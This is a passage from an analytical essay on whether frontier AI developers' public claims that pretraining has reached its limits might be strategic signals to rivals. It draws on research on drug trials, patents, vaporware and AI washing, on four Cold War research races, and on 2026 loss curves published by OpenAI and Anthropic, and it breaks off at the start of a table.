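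It is also harder to tell whether two AI projects use the same approach. Krieger could match drugs by the molecule in the body they act on. Two developers who both say they are scaling up pretraining may use different data, model designs and training methods, and one of these differences alone may explain why one run failed. Krieger asks how informative a failure is when a product combines many technologies, and gives smartphones and self-driving cars as examples.

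AI research moves faster than drug development. A phase II trial takes years, so a drug company that wrongly abandons a mechanism may never find out, whereas an AI developer can test a competitor's claim in smaller runs within months. But a competitor can also train and release a new model in six months, the period over which Krieger measured reactions, so a false claim could be useful even if it were believed only briefly.

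Finally, there are too few frontier developers for this kind of statistics. Suppose that six developers each had one project comparable to a drug trial and behaved like Krieger's companies. In the six months after a close rival quit, the expected number of developers quitting would be 0.30, compared with 0.14 if there had been no news. Nobody could detect that difference by observing six developers. If one AI developer abandons an approach after another's announcement, the announcement may have been the cause, but a single case can't show it.

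### Patents and papers as messages to rivals

Companies also tell rivals about their research through patents and scientific papers. A 2011 US reform changed the rule for two inventors with the same idea, giving the patent to the first inventor to file instead of the first to invent. This started a race to file, which put companies that were slow to file in a field at a disadvantage.

*Strategic Scientific Disclosure* (Valentine, Zhang and Zheng, 2025) found that these companies began publishing more scientific papers in the fields where they lagged. Once a result is public, a rival can no longer patent it as new. The tactic seems to have worked, since the patent office rejected more of their rivals' applications as obvious or not new. The effect was stronger where inventors moved between companies more often, which would have helped a company know that it was behind.

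Every statement in such a paper may be true. Readers would be wrong only if they took the burst of publishing as a sign of leadership or generosity, when it more likely came from a company that had fallen behind. AI developers may care less about blocking patents, but one that is behind could similarly publish a method to stop a rival from profiting by keeping it secret.

The same reform had a different effect on companies' prose descriptions of their research. *The Impact of the Leahy-Smith America Invents Act on Firms' R&D Disclosure* (2020) found that innovation-intensive companies cut these descriptions more than other companies did, especially when they worried about helping competitors. So more competition led some companies to publish more science and others to describe their research less, and perhaps some did both. An outsider who counted only a company's papers, or read only its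 reports to investors, could misjudge how open it was.

Patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months, but a company can announce its application sooner. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) models a technology leader deciding whether to do so. The announcement reveals that the leader's research succeeded, but not how. If a follower's research is rather different, it learns little about its own chances and worries about infringing the patent, so it may stop. If its research is very similar, the leader's success suggests that its own project will work too, so it may invest more.

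A test of the model used 1,797 press releases in which US companies announced pending patents between 2015 and 2021. Announcements were less common in industries whose companies described their products in similar terms, a rough measure of similar research. The model predicts this because those are the industries where an announcement would encourage rivals.

They also predicted more announcements in industries where companies respond to a competitor's expansion by cutting back rather than competing harder. Announcements occurred in 35% of the first group of industries and 30% of the second. With about 150 industries in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of that size, although the relationship is clearer in regressions that control for the number of very small companies. The data compare industries and don't track how individual rivals reacted, so they are stronger evidence for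 the model's account of when companies make announcements than for its account of how rivals respond.

Frontier AI developers do very similar research, so under the model they should keep quiet about successes. The similarity makes one developer's success more encouraging to its rivals, but it should also make a failure more discouraging, as Krieger found for drugs with the same disease and mechanism. A developer that wanted to discourage its rivals with a false claim of limits would therefore gain most when they were all working on the same approach, provided that the rivals believed the claim and had no good results of their own.

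*Using patents to mislead rivals* (Langinier, 2005) comes closest to modelling a developer's claim that an approach has reached its limits. In the model, an inventor knows how far her invention can still be improved, but her rival doesn't. The rival tries to infer from whether she patents it whether further research is worthwhile. Langinier shows that the inventor may choose whether to patent in order to mislead him. An AI developer has similar private knowledge when it makes such a claim.

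No one seems to have tested this model directly on real companies. A test would need a record of what the inventor believed about her invention when she decided whether to patent it, and patent files don't contain one. *Misleading Patent Signals* (Reilly, 2024) finds that legal scholars have mostly ignored or played down the ways patents can mislead.

The nearest evidence again comes from drug companies. *Sharpen Your Sword for Litigation* uses the dates when established companies learned that a competitor was about to enter their market. It finds that they intentionally split up and delayed the full disclosure of their patent rights using continuation patents, which are follow-up applications based on an earlier one. This is good evidence that companies time their disclosures with rivals in mind. It shows that they kept rivals uninformed, but not that they misled them about where research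 could lead.

### Software announced long before it exists

Software companies have often announced products that were far from ready, which the industry calls vaporware. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) studied 123 important software products that companies announced in advance between 1985 and 1995, and found that 47% arrived more than three months late.

A product can be late because the company lied about its release date or because programmers underestimated the work, as they regularly do. To separate the two, Bayus, Jain and Rao worked out when a company would gain from announcing a date it expected to miss, which it might do to keep rivals from developing a competing product. They then checked whether the delays fitted that motive, and concluded that the delays were consistent with some companies having used vaporware on purpose.

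That conclusion applies to a group of products and doesn't identify any particular lie. A company with a motive to announce too early may also have an unusually difficult product to build, and then its delay would look strategic even if its managers had believed the date they announced. Minutes of a meeting in which engineers told managers that the date was impossible would be much better evidence of a lie. Some economists have doubted that deliberate vaporware is common, because a company that practised it would ruin its reputation.

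A later model, *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, shows why a company might take the risk anyway. In the model, an established company and a possible entrant each have a private estimate of whether a new product would sell. Announcing the product may discourage the entrant, so the established company sometimes has a reason to make a false announcement.

Like vaporware, a false claim of limits can persuade a rival to stay away, though it exaggerates the obstacles rather than the company's progress. It is also harder to expose. Customers notice when an announced release date passes, but a company that said "larger models no longer improve much" can later explain that it meant the methods of the time.

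### Whether competition makes companies exaggerate their AI investment

According to economic theory, companies may overstate their AI spending to impress investors, which regulators call AI washing, or understate it to avoid alerting competitors, which is known as AI hushing. Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, tested which of these increases when a company faces pressure from technological rivals.

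For this measure, Ju ranked companies among their peers each year by how much AI investment they described in their reports, and again by how much they actually made, and divided each ranking into ten groups. The score is the group number for described investment minus the group number for actual investment. A company in the ninth group for described investment and the fourth for actual investment would score +5, which counts as washing. One in the third and eighth groups, respectively, would score −5, which counts as hushing. The reports described past investment, so a positive score does not just reflect optimism about the future.

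Companies that talk a lot about AI might also choose to enter competitive fields, so a simple comparison could mislead. Ju therefore used state tax credits for research and breakthroughs in AI, both of which can increase pressure from rivals for reasons outside a company's control. More pressure led to more AI washing, especially among companies that stood to gain more from the stock market. Companies that engaged in it attracted more capital, but later ran less efficiently and innovated slightly less in AI than companies that reported accurately. Investors, who are supposed to be among the more sceptical listeners, apparently didn't fully discount the exaggeration.

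The effect disappeared where companies had much to lose by informing competitors, which roughly fits the model of a speaker with two audiences. Frontier developers have much to lose this way, so Ju's main result may not apply to them. The missing effect doesn't show that they hush, either, because the absence of extra washing isn't evidence of understatement.

Ju studied statements by public companies in general, which may invest in AI mostly by using it, about money they had already spent. A company knows what it spent far better than it knows whether a research approach still has promise, so honest error should be less common in these statements than in claims that an approach has hit its limits. The measure also depends on rankings, so if every company in a peer group exaggerated to the same degree, their order would stay the same and the measure would record no washing.

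## Four government research races: graphite, the Moon, chemical and biological weapons, missile defence

Company records seldom show what managers believed when they made a statement, or why a rival reacted as it did. Governments keep fuller records, and many from the Second World War and the Cold War are now open to the public. Historians can sometimes use them to compare what one government knew and said with what another believed, though they still disagree about much because the records have gaps.

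### Graphite, 1940 to 1941

A nuclear reactor runs when the neutrons released by each splitting uranium atom split at least one more. Slow neutrons do this best, so a reactor that uses natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons but absorbs very few. When the war began, the main candidates were heavy water, which was extremely scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. Nobody had reliably measured how many neutrons pure carbon absorbs. Physicists express absorption in millibarns (mb), and lower is better for a reactor.

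Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had wanted since 1935 to keep research on chain reactions secret. His first serious attempt, recounted in Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, failed. In spring 1939, he and his friends asked laboratories in the United States, Britain and France to hold back their results. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused, partly because an American news release had wrongly said that others had already announced their discovery. The French then published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and scientists in Germany and Britain alerted their governments.

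Szilard did better in 1940. He sent the journal Physical Review a paper on chain reactions in uranium and carbon, which the editor, Tate (1940), acknowledged on 14 February, and asked for it not to be printed yet. In April, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson at Columbia University measured carbon's absorption at 3.0 mb, low enough for a reactor. When Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, also asked him to withhold it, and he did. Within months, a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit was reviewing American papers on fission before publication. (Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history, dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June.)

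In Germany, Werner Heisenberg had predicted in 1939 that carbon would absorb about 3 mb, and a colleague had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8. In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite made by Siemens. They measured 9.2 mb, subtracted what they thought the impurities absorbed, and got 7.5 mb for carbon itself, give or take 1. Bothe concluded that carbon was hardly usable. The German project turned to heavy water and never obtained enough.

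Weart argued in 1976 that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. On this view, the Americans left a German mistake uncorrected but told no lie. Their silence also affected their allies. French physicists who escaped to England preferred heavy water, and the British followed them in treating carbon as an unlikely choice.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this account. They translated the German reports and recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data:

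| Material | Wartime figure (mb) | Corrected figure (mb) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, Germany | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| AGX graphite, United States | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Speer graphite, United States | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| AGOT graphite, used in the first reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | 7.5 (Bothe); 3.0, later 4.9 (Fermi's team) | 3.2 |

Both sides worked out absorption from how far neutrons travelled through a block of graphite:

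absorption = 1 / (3 × N² × S × L²)

N is the number of carbon atoms in a given volume, L is the distance, and S measures how readily carbon scatters neutrons. Both sides took S to be about 4 barns (1 barn is 1,000 mb) when it should have been about 4.9, so their results were roughly a fifth too high. Fermi's 3.0, which Szilard fought to keep secret, was close to the true value only because other errors happened to lower it.

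Bothe's larger problem was boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million can spoil graphite. A colleague's analysis had found no boron, and Bothe's own test missed it because he burned some graphite and measured the ash, not knowing that boron escapes during burning. Fermi had run the same test two weeks earlier, and his result puzzled him too. In April 1941, Wilhelm Hanle at the University of Göttingen found about seven parts per million of boron in the Siemens graphite.

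The German army therefore knew about the boron when it reviewed the project in February 1942. Its officials still rejected graphite because they thought it was practically impossible to make it any purer. Germany had received no American petroleum coke, the best raw material for pure graphite, since January 1940, and its steel industry was short of every kind of coke. The Americans found unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania and had the industrial priority to order tons of graphite made from it. Their first reactor began operating on 2 December 1942.

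Publishing Fermi's figure in 1940 would have given the Germans a strong hint that something other than carbon was absorbing neutrons in their graphite. But they learned that from Hanle within three months of Bothe's experiment, and it didn't change the decision. Earlier publication might have led them to look for cleaner coke while the army was still interested, but Germany was running out of it. Park and colleagues' explanation therefore seems stronger than Weart's, although the army's review also cited carbon's supposedly high absorption, so the error may have mattered a little.

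Heisenberg contributed a lot to the legend of Bothe's blunder. He said in 1967 that air between Bothe's graphite blocks had ruined the measurement. Park and colleagues calculate that even 1% of air would have raised the result by about 10 mb, which doesn't fit the data. Heisenberg had his own reputation to protect, but he may also have believed the story.

### What Flyorov noticed in American journals

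American secrecy about fission had an effect in the Soviet Union that Szilard hadn't planned. Soviet nuclear research stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941, and most of the country's physicists moved to war work. Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist serving in the army, thought the research should resume. According to The New York Review of Books, he noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics and concluded that the United States had a secret project. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942.

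Flyorov could draw this conclusion because American physicists had published freely until 1940. If they had never written about fission, he could have inferred nothing from the absence of papers in 1942. He also had to consider whether they had simply moved on to other work, as his Soviet colleagues had. Suppose he started with a 30% probability of a secret American project, and thought the papers would disappear 90% of the time if there was one and 30% of the time if there wasn't. The missing papers should then have raised his estimate to 56%. If the papers had only a 10% chance of disappearing without a secret project, his estimate should have risen to 79%.

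The secret project existed by 1942, but the same inference would have been premature in the summer of 1940. Breit and his colleagues were then censoring themselves without government involvement, and the government's uranium committee was barely active.

It is unclear how much Flyorov's letter achieved. Stalin authorised new research in September 1942, but according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet atomic industry*, Soviet intelligence was also gathering remarkable information about British and later American work. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biographical article, links Flyorov's recall from the front in 1943 to intelligence reports that confirmed that the Western project existed. Stalin made the bomb a top industrial priority only after Hiroshima.

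Withholding papers therefore protected the details of American research but helped reveal that it existed. AI developers run the same risk when they stop publishing on a subject. Flyorov took the silence as a sign that the Americans had results worth hiding, whereas in the usual theory of disclosure it would suggest bad results.

### The Moon: a report that was true for about a year

President Kennedy committed the United States in 1961 to landing a man on the Moon. Bernard Lovell, director of the Jodrell Bank radio observatory in England, visited the Soviet Union in 1963 and described the trip in a letter to NASA that July. Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had told him that the country had rejected a crewed landing for the time being. The reasons Lovell passed on were that nobody knew how to protect cosmonauts from solar radiation, that launching enough equipment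 to bring them home safely would cost too much, and that robots could do the science more cheaply.

This claim of limits reached NASA secondhand. American intelligence analysts had taken a different view that spring. They saw a better-than-even chance that the Soviet Union would try to land men on the Moon ahead of the United States or in close competition with it, though they allowed that Soviet aims might be more modest. Their memorandum later appeared in The Black Vault's *Soviet Intentions Concerning Manned Lunar Landing, 25 April 1963*.

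Keldysh's statement seems to have been roughly accurate when he made it. Soviet engineers were already developing the N1, a giant rocket that could serve a lunar mission, but the leadership didn't approve a landing programme until August 1964. An American who treated Lovell's letter as settled fact would have been wrong after about 13 months, though nobody had lied to him.

Keldysh may also have been testing American interest in cooperating. According to The Space Review, the Soviet academician Anatoly Blagonravov wrote to NASA's deputy administrator, Hugh Dryden, in early September 1963, proposing that the two countries begin discussing a joint crewed landing once both had put instruments on the Moon. Scientists who had given up on crewed landings for good would have had little reason to suggest this. Later that month, Kennedy proposed a joint expedition in a speech to the United Nations.

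On 26 October, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said publicly that his country had no current plans to send cosmonauts to the Moon. American officials replied that their programme would continue on schedule, as N.Z. Press Association's *Moon Race Withdrawal Worries Congressmen* reported. But Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in the Senate, said Khrushchev had given Apollo's opponents new ammunition, and the programme's supporters in Congress were worried. In early November, Khrushchev told American visitors that he had never said he was giving up.

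Apollo was already under attack for other reasons. *Moonport*, a history of the programme's launch facilities, describes how scientists had begun to ask whether the programme was taking too much money and skilled labour, and whether the United States had to beat the Russians. Khrushchev's remark helped people who already wanted to spend less. It didn't stop the programme, which had a presidential deadline and a large organisation behind it.

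The influence of such reports on the people running Apollo is harder to establish. Historians have long known what the White House and NASA decided, but according to The Space Review, they lacked a detailed record of why, including how much knowledge of Soviet activities, accurate or not, affected budgets and schedules.

The Soviet Union's N1 Moon rocket had failed on both of its test flights by the time American astronauts landed in July 1969, and it failed twice more before the programme ended in the 1970s. After the American landing, Soviet officials denied that they had been racing. Many people in the West believed them, and some concluded that the United States had spent a fortune competing against nobody. The Soviet press began to describe the effort in 1989, and late that year visiting American engineers saw a Soviet lunar lander at the Moscow Aviation Institute.

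The denial was false, and the officials who had run the programme knew it, although some of the spokesmen who repeated it may not have. It lasted about 20 years because the evidence against it was kept in closed buildings. An intact lander was much harder to explain away than a rumour because it was physical evidence that a mission had been planned.

### Chemical and biological weapons: a renunciation that rivals doubted

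On 25 November 1969, the United States announced that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, calls this a highly unusual and unanticipated step. The government destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted its facilities to other uses. The Soviet Union at first opposed a treaty against biological weapons, but changed its position in 1971 and joined the 1972 treaty.

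The Soviet Union then broke the treaty on a large scale. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and production plants, many of which claimed to do civilian work. The full size of the programme became known only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

American intelligence fed Moscow false information about weapons research in those years. David Wise's *Cassidy's Run* (2000) describes Joseph Cassidy, an American army sergeant who worked for the FBI while Soviet military intelligence thought he was its spy. In the 1960s, he handed over documents that made an unsuccessful line of American nerve gas research look like a success. The FBI and the army wanted Soviet chemists to waste years on a dead end.

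This deception was the opposite of a false claim of limits, because it presented a failed approach as a promising one. But the planners could not be sure that everyone else would fail with it too, and Wise raises the possibility that Soviet chemists who followed the false lead made advances of their own.

Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, argues in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that American intelligence undercut the 1969 renunciation of biological weapons with a separate deception. It used Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the United States, and other channels to tell the Soviets falsely that the American programme was continuing in secret. The Soviet leadership stepped up its own programme in the early 1970s, at about the time these reports were arriving.

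A Soviet analyst then had two contradictory accounts from the same government. Destroying the stockpiles was a real sacrifice, which made the American claim more credible, but it could not prove that there was no hidden laboratory. Polyakov's reports appeared to be secrets that the Americans wanted to keep, so the analyst had a reason to trust them over a presidential announcement. The deception exploited the sensible habit of giving more weight to evidence that the other side does not seem to have chosen to reveal.

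A later history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, described in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), also suggests that false American stories may have contributed to the Soviet expansion. Zilinskas writes in a paper for the National Defense University that the Politburo, the Central Committee and the General Staff made the crucial decisions. Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from civilian scientists who heard things from military colleagues, sometimes in relaxed conversation. That is weak evidence for what the leaders believed or why they acted, so the link remains uncertain.

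The expansion might have happened without Polyakov. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons long before 1969, its leaders had little trust in American promises, and some of its biologists were eager to apply the new science of genetic engineering. But the Americans' false reports of an American programme could only have weakened the case for stopping, and they gave anyone in Moscow who wanted a larger programme an argument for it.

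### Missile defence: a rigged test that wasn't

President Reagan announced in March 1983 that the United States would try to develop a defence against nuclear missiles. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative, nicknamed Star Wars. The army was already testing an interceptor meant to find an incoming warhead by its heat and collide with it. In each test, it launched a target from California and an interceptor from an island range in the Pacific. After three failures, an interceptor hit its target in June 1984.

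Nine years later, the New York Times reported that officials had rigged the successful test. According to the Los Angeles Times' summary of the allegations, *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says* (18 August 1993), four unnamed former officials said the deception had helped persuade the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars on a response. They also said false information had reached Congress and helped win money for the programme. By November, *SDI* (1993), an article in Arms Control Today, was treating the rigging as fact.

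The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigated the government's activities for Congress, published its findings in July 1994. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirms that the Defense Department had a deception plan, but for the first two tests. If the interceptor came close and missed, the plan would have made the miss look like a hit. The purpose was to influence what Soviet officials thought of American missile defences. The plan didn't affect the outcome of either test, and the department dropped it before the third. (The four tests took place in 1983 and 1984, as GAO records, whereas the Los Angeles Times put the three earlier attempts in 1984.)

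GAO also examined the data from the fourth test and found that the interceptor had hit the target, guided by its own heat sensor rather than a beacon, and that the collision had destroyed the target without an explosive. However, the army had made the target easier for the sensor to detect, and the Defense Department had not told Congress about this or about the deception plan. GAO considered the change to the target reasonable, given doubts about the sensor, and concluded that the department had not misrepresented the test.

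Even so, a member of Congress who heard only that the interceptor had hit its target would probably have overestimated how well it could find an ordinary warhead. The report of a hit was true but incomplete. The more dramatic story of a wholly faked test drew attention away from this smaller and better documented problem.

It is also doubtful that the deception cost the Soviet Union tens of billions of dollars. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the Soviet response to the whole missile defence programme from official documents and the notes of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the defence industry. Soon after Reagan's speech, Soviet officials set up a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov. It concluded that even prototypes of the laser and particle-beam weapons in the American plans were unlikely before about 2000.

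The Soviet defence industry pushed for a large programme anyway. In July 1985, the leadership approved two collections of projects on missile defence and space weapons. Many of the projects had begun years earlier, and the industry probably bundled them to get more dependable funding. Skif, for instance, was a space laser project that dated from 1976 and still had no suitable laser in 1984. Officials ordered engineers to launch a mock-up as early as 1986, but it didn't fly until May 1987 and failed to reach orbit. Work on its successor had stopped by that September.

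By then, Soviet planners had found cheaper ways to counter an American missile defence. The leadership had asked for them after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, and the military and the industry proposed faster-burning engines, rotating missiles that would be harder for lasers to heat, and better decoys. Most of the proposals relied on existing technology. One study considered fitting a large missile with eight separate second stages, to give a defender many more targets soon after launch. The Soviet Union never put this set of measures into service, but Podvig argues that having the plans gave its leaders the confidence to pursue arms reductions.

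American missile defence therefore spurred some Soviet spending, but Podvig's evidence suggests that Soviet ministries wanted money and used the American programme to argue for it. His documents concern the programme as a whole and don't show the effect of any one test. The claim that deception caused the spending comes from unnamed former officials, who may have liked to think that their side had outwitted Moscow. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, also looked into this history, and the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* reports that he found misunderstandings and missed opportunities as well as deception.

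### Who wanted to believe it

A claim can change what a rival government does without convincing its best-informed experts, as long as someone with influence benefits from repeating it. Velikhov's commission assessed American missile defence soberly, but the defence industry stood to gain if the leadership took the American programme more seriously, and in 1985 the industry got most of what it wanted. Khrushchev's remark about the Moon was useful to American politicians who already opposed Apollo.

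The quality of the evidence mattered less than one might expect. Destroying weapons stockpiles failed to reassure Moscow, while an offhand remark by Khrushchev, which committed him to nothing, alarmed Apollo's supporters in Congress. The effect of American secrecy about fission depended on what each country's physicists were trying to learn. The Germans wanted to know how many neutrons carbon absorbs, and the secrecy may have kept a useful correction from them. Flyorov wanted to know what the Americans were doing, and the absence of published papers was evidence of that, which helped convince him that his country should start its own project.

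American officials also had little control over how Soviet readers used the false reports they were sent. Polyakov's may have encouraged the programme that the treaty was meant to prevent, and Cassidy's may have led Soviet chemists to something useful. The evidence doesn't establish that either operation made the Soviets work harder, so the cautious conclusion is only that a false claim about research can have that effect.

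### Why famous cases mislead

People remember these four races because they make good stories, with a brilliant physicist's mistake, a faked rocket test or a spy whose lies came true. Historians rarely write about ordinary honest statements that rivals believed and that turned out to be right, and journalists write about them even less.

Suppose governments made 1,000 statements to rivals about their research, and 100 of them were false. If 10% of the false statements became famous but only 1% of the true ones did, a historian who studied only the famous ones would find 10 false and 9 true. He might conclude that about half of all such statements were false, when only 10% were.

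Famous examples are an even poorer guide to how well deceptions work. A rival that quietly abandons a good line of research after a false report may never find out it was deceived, and the successful deceiver has every reason to keep the method secret for next time, which would make deception look less effective than it is. But officials who took part in an operation may exaggerate its success after they retire, which would make deception look more effective, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

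Retelling also makes cases simpler. The story that Germany failed to build a reactor because of one bad experiment has lasted longer than the German army's own explanation of its choice. A mistake by one man is easier to remember than a shortage of petroleum coke. To get a fairer sample, a researcher could start with an archive such as Kataev's, list every American claim that Soviet officials discussed, including the dull and accurate ones, and count how many changed a decision.

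## What was said about the limits of pretraining, and what later data show

Since 2023, some AI leaders have said that pretraining is reaching its limits, and others have denied it. Outsiders could only guess who was right until late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss figures within two weeks of each other. Outsiders can now check the earlier statements against those figures.

### Nine statements, 2023 to 2026

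The debate over the limits of pretraining peaked in November 2024. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on its predecessor. Bloomberg then published similar reports about Google and Anthropic. That same week, Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He had been OpenAI's chief scientist until May 2024, and his new start-up, Safe Superintelligence, had far less computing power than the companies he was describing.

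Altman and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, took the opposite view within days. Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, did the same a year later, when Google released Gemini 3.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Kind of limit | Speaker's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Altman, at MIT | "the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models" | More parameters no longer the way forward | OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier and would gain if rivals stopped building bigger models |
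| November 2024 | Unnamed staff, in the press | The newest large models had improved less than their makers hoped | Diminishing returns from particular training runs | Unknown |
| November 2024 | Sutskever, to Reuters | Results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued | Diminishing returns from pretraining in general | His start-up couldn't match its rivals' computing power |
| November 2024 | Amodei, on Lex Fridman's podcast | Scaling would probably continue | Denial | Anthropic needed investors to pay for larger runs |
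| November 2024 | Altman, on X | "there is no wall" | Denial, with no approach named | OpenAI needed investors too |
| December 2024 | Sutskever, at the NeurIPS conference | "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" | Shortage of data, since there is only one internet | As before |
| November 2025 | Vinyals, on X | "No walls in sight" | Denial, about pretraining | Google was launching Gemini 3 |
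| November 2025 | Sutskever, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast | The age of scaling was over and the field was "back to the age of research" | Size alone no longer enough | As before |
| November 2026 | Stanford's AI100 panel, as Constantin summarised it | Scaling was hitting limits | Not specified in the summary | No obvious commercial one |

Every executive and founder in the table said something that suited his company, including those who turned out to be right. A speaker's stake is a good reason to give his words less weight, but here it doesn't help tell the true statements from the false ones.

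The speakers were also talking about different things. Altman's 2023 remark was about the number of parameters, while Sutskever's conference talk was about the supply of text. "There is no wall" could be true even if pretraining had stopped improving altogether, as long as another approach was still working. Newspapers tended to present these statements as one debate about whether AI had "hit a wall", which made Altman and Sutskever seem to contradict each other more than they did.

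### OpenAI's loss from GPT-3.5 to late 2026

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. According to Cotra and Denain, who work at the AI evaluation group METR, the data cover 13 models, and OpenAI tested them all on the same held-out code from its own codebase. Some of the values:

| Model | Date | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
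| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o1 | late 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but by less than 0.01 between GPT-4 and o3, two years later. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, still scored much the same, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. The one exception in between was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had called Orion. OpenAI didn't match its loss until GPT-5.5.

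Cotra and Denain fitted loss over time with two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. The exact multiple is uncertain because only a few models fall after the breakpoint. 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times.

The breakpoint also appears later on the chart than it occurred inside the company, because the chart places models at their release dates and a developer finishes pretraining a model some time before releasing it. OpenAI's researchers probably saw signs of the improvement in 2025, when the results available outside the company still showed three flat years.

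The later fall in loss shows that it had not reached a floor in 2024 or 2025. It doesn't show whether scaling up had stopped working in those years, because OpenAI plotted loss against time rather than the computing power used for each model. Raschka, who says he argued throughout 2025 that pretraining was not plateauing, would still like to see loss plotted against computing power.

Without it, a flat stretch has several possible explanations. OpenAI may not have been trying very hard. SemiAnalysis says it kept reusing one pretrained base, and a developer's loss doesn't fall while it does that. OpenAI may also have tried and failed, as gw suggests. Or it may have scaled up competently and gained little, as Sutskever's word "plateaued" implies.

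GPT-4.5 is the best clue, but it is ambiguous. Its loss was 3% below GPT-4o's. If b, the exponent in the scaling law, is again 0.05, ten times the computing power should have lowered loss to about 0.89 times GPT-4o's. GPT-4.5 therefore fell well short of the prediction if it used ten times as much computing power as GPT-4o, but roughly matched it if it used twice as much. OpenAI hasn't published how much it used, and nobody outside the company knows the right value of b for this test.

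The same formula gives a rough idea of what caused the acceleration in 2026. At the new rate, loss would fall from 0.90 to about 0.74 in a year. To achieve that alone, computing power would have to grow about 45-fold if b is 0.05, or about 7-fold if b is 0.1. Before 2026, growth of 1.6-fold or less would have been enough to produce the yearly decline. It seems unlikely that any company scaled up its training runs so abruptly, so better data and methods probably account for much of the acceleration, unless the measurement was wrong. According to 机器之心's account of his essay, Kaplan says that algorithms at his own company have improved so rapidly that they account for most of the growth in what its models can do.

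### Anthropic's loss over the same years

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. 机器之心 lists the values:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
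| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's loss of 0.225 and OpenAI's loss of 0.732 cannot be compared directly. Kaplan warned that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Percentage changes are a reasonable way to compare the shapes because they remove differences in units, though not differences in test text.

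From March 2023 to early 2025, Anthropic's loss fell by 11%. OpenAI's fell by about 1% between GPT-4 and o3, over nearly the same period. Anthropic started from a weaker model, so some of its gain was catching up. Still, one of the two companies was getting steady improvements from pretraining, so it seems unlikely that pretraining in general had been exhausted.

Anthropic did have a period without improvement, when three successive Sonnet models, from June 2024 to February 2025, had the same loss to three decimal places. That fits the press reports of November 2024. But the losses would also be identical if Anthropic had kept the same pretrained model and improved only its later training. Kaplan's figures are consistent with both explanations.

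Anthropic's progress also sped up in 2026, but by less than OpenAI's. Loss fell by 20% in the 37 months from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, or about 7% a year, and by another 10% in the next seven months, or about 17% a year. That is two and a half times as fast, compared with seven times at OpenAI. The comparison favors Anthropic because it includes an unreleased Anthropic model, while METR's fit for OpenAI includes no unreleased models.

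Google, the third company in the 2024 press reports, has published no such curve, although Don't Worry About the Vase asked it to. Vinyals's statement about Gemini 3 therefore remains unchecked. Two weeks of silence is only weak evidence of poor results, because the industry has always kept these figures secret.

### How ability rose while loss stayed flat

A person who had known OpenAI's loss figures in 2024 and nothing else might have told investors that the company had stalled. To show why that would have been wrong, Kaplan set loss beside a measure of ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score, and Anthropic keeps an internal version of it. Faisal and 机器之心 report these scores:

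| Model | Loss, on its developer's own scale | Score on Anthropic's index |
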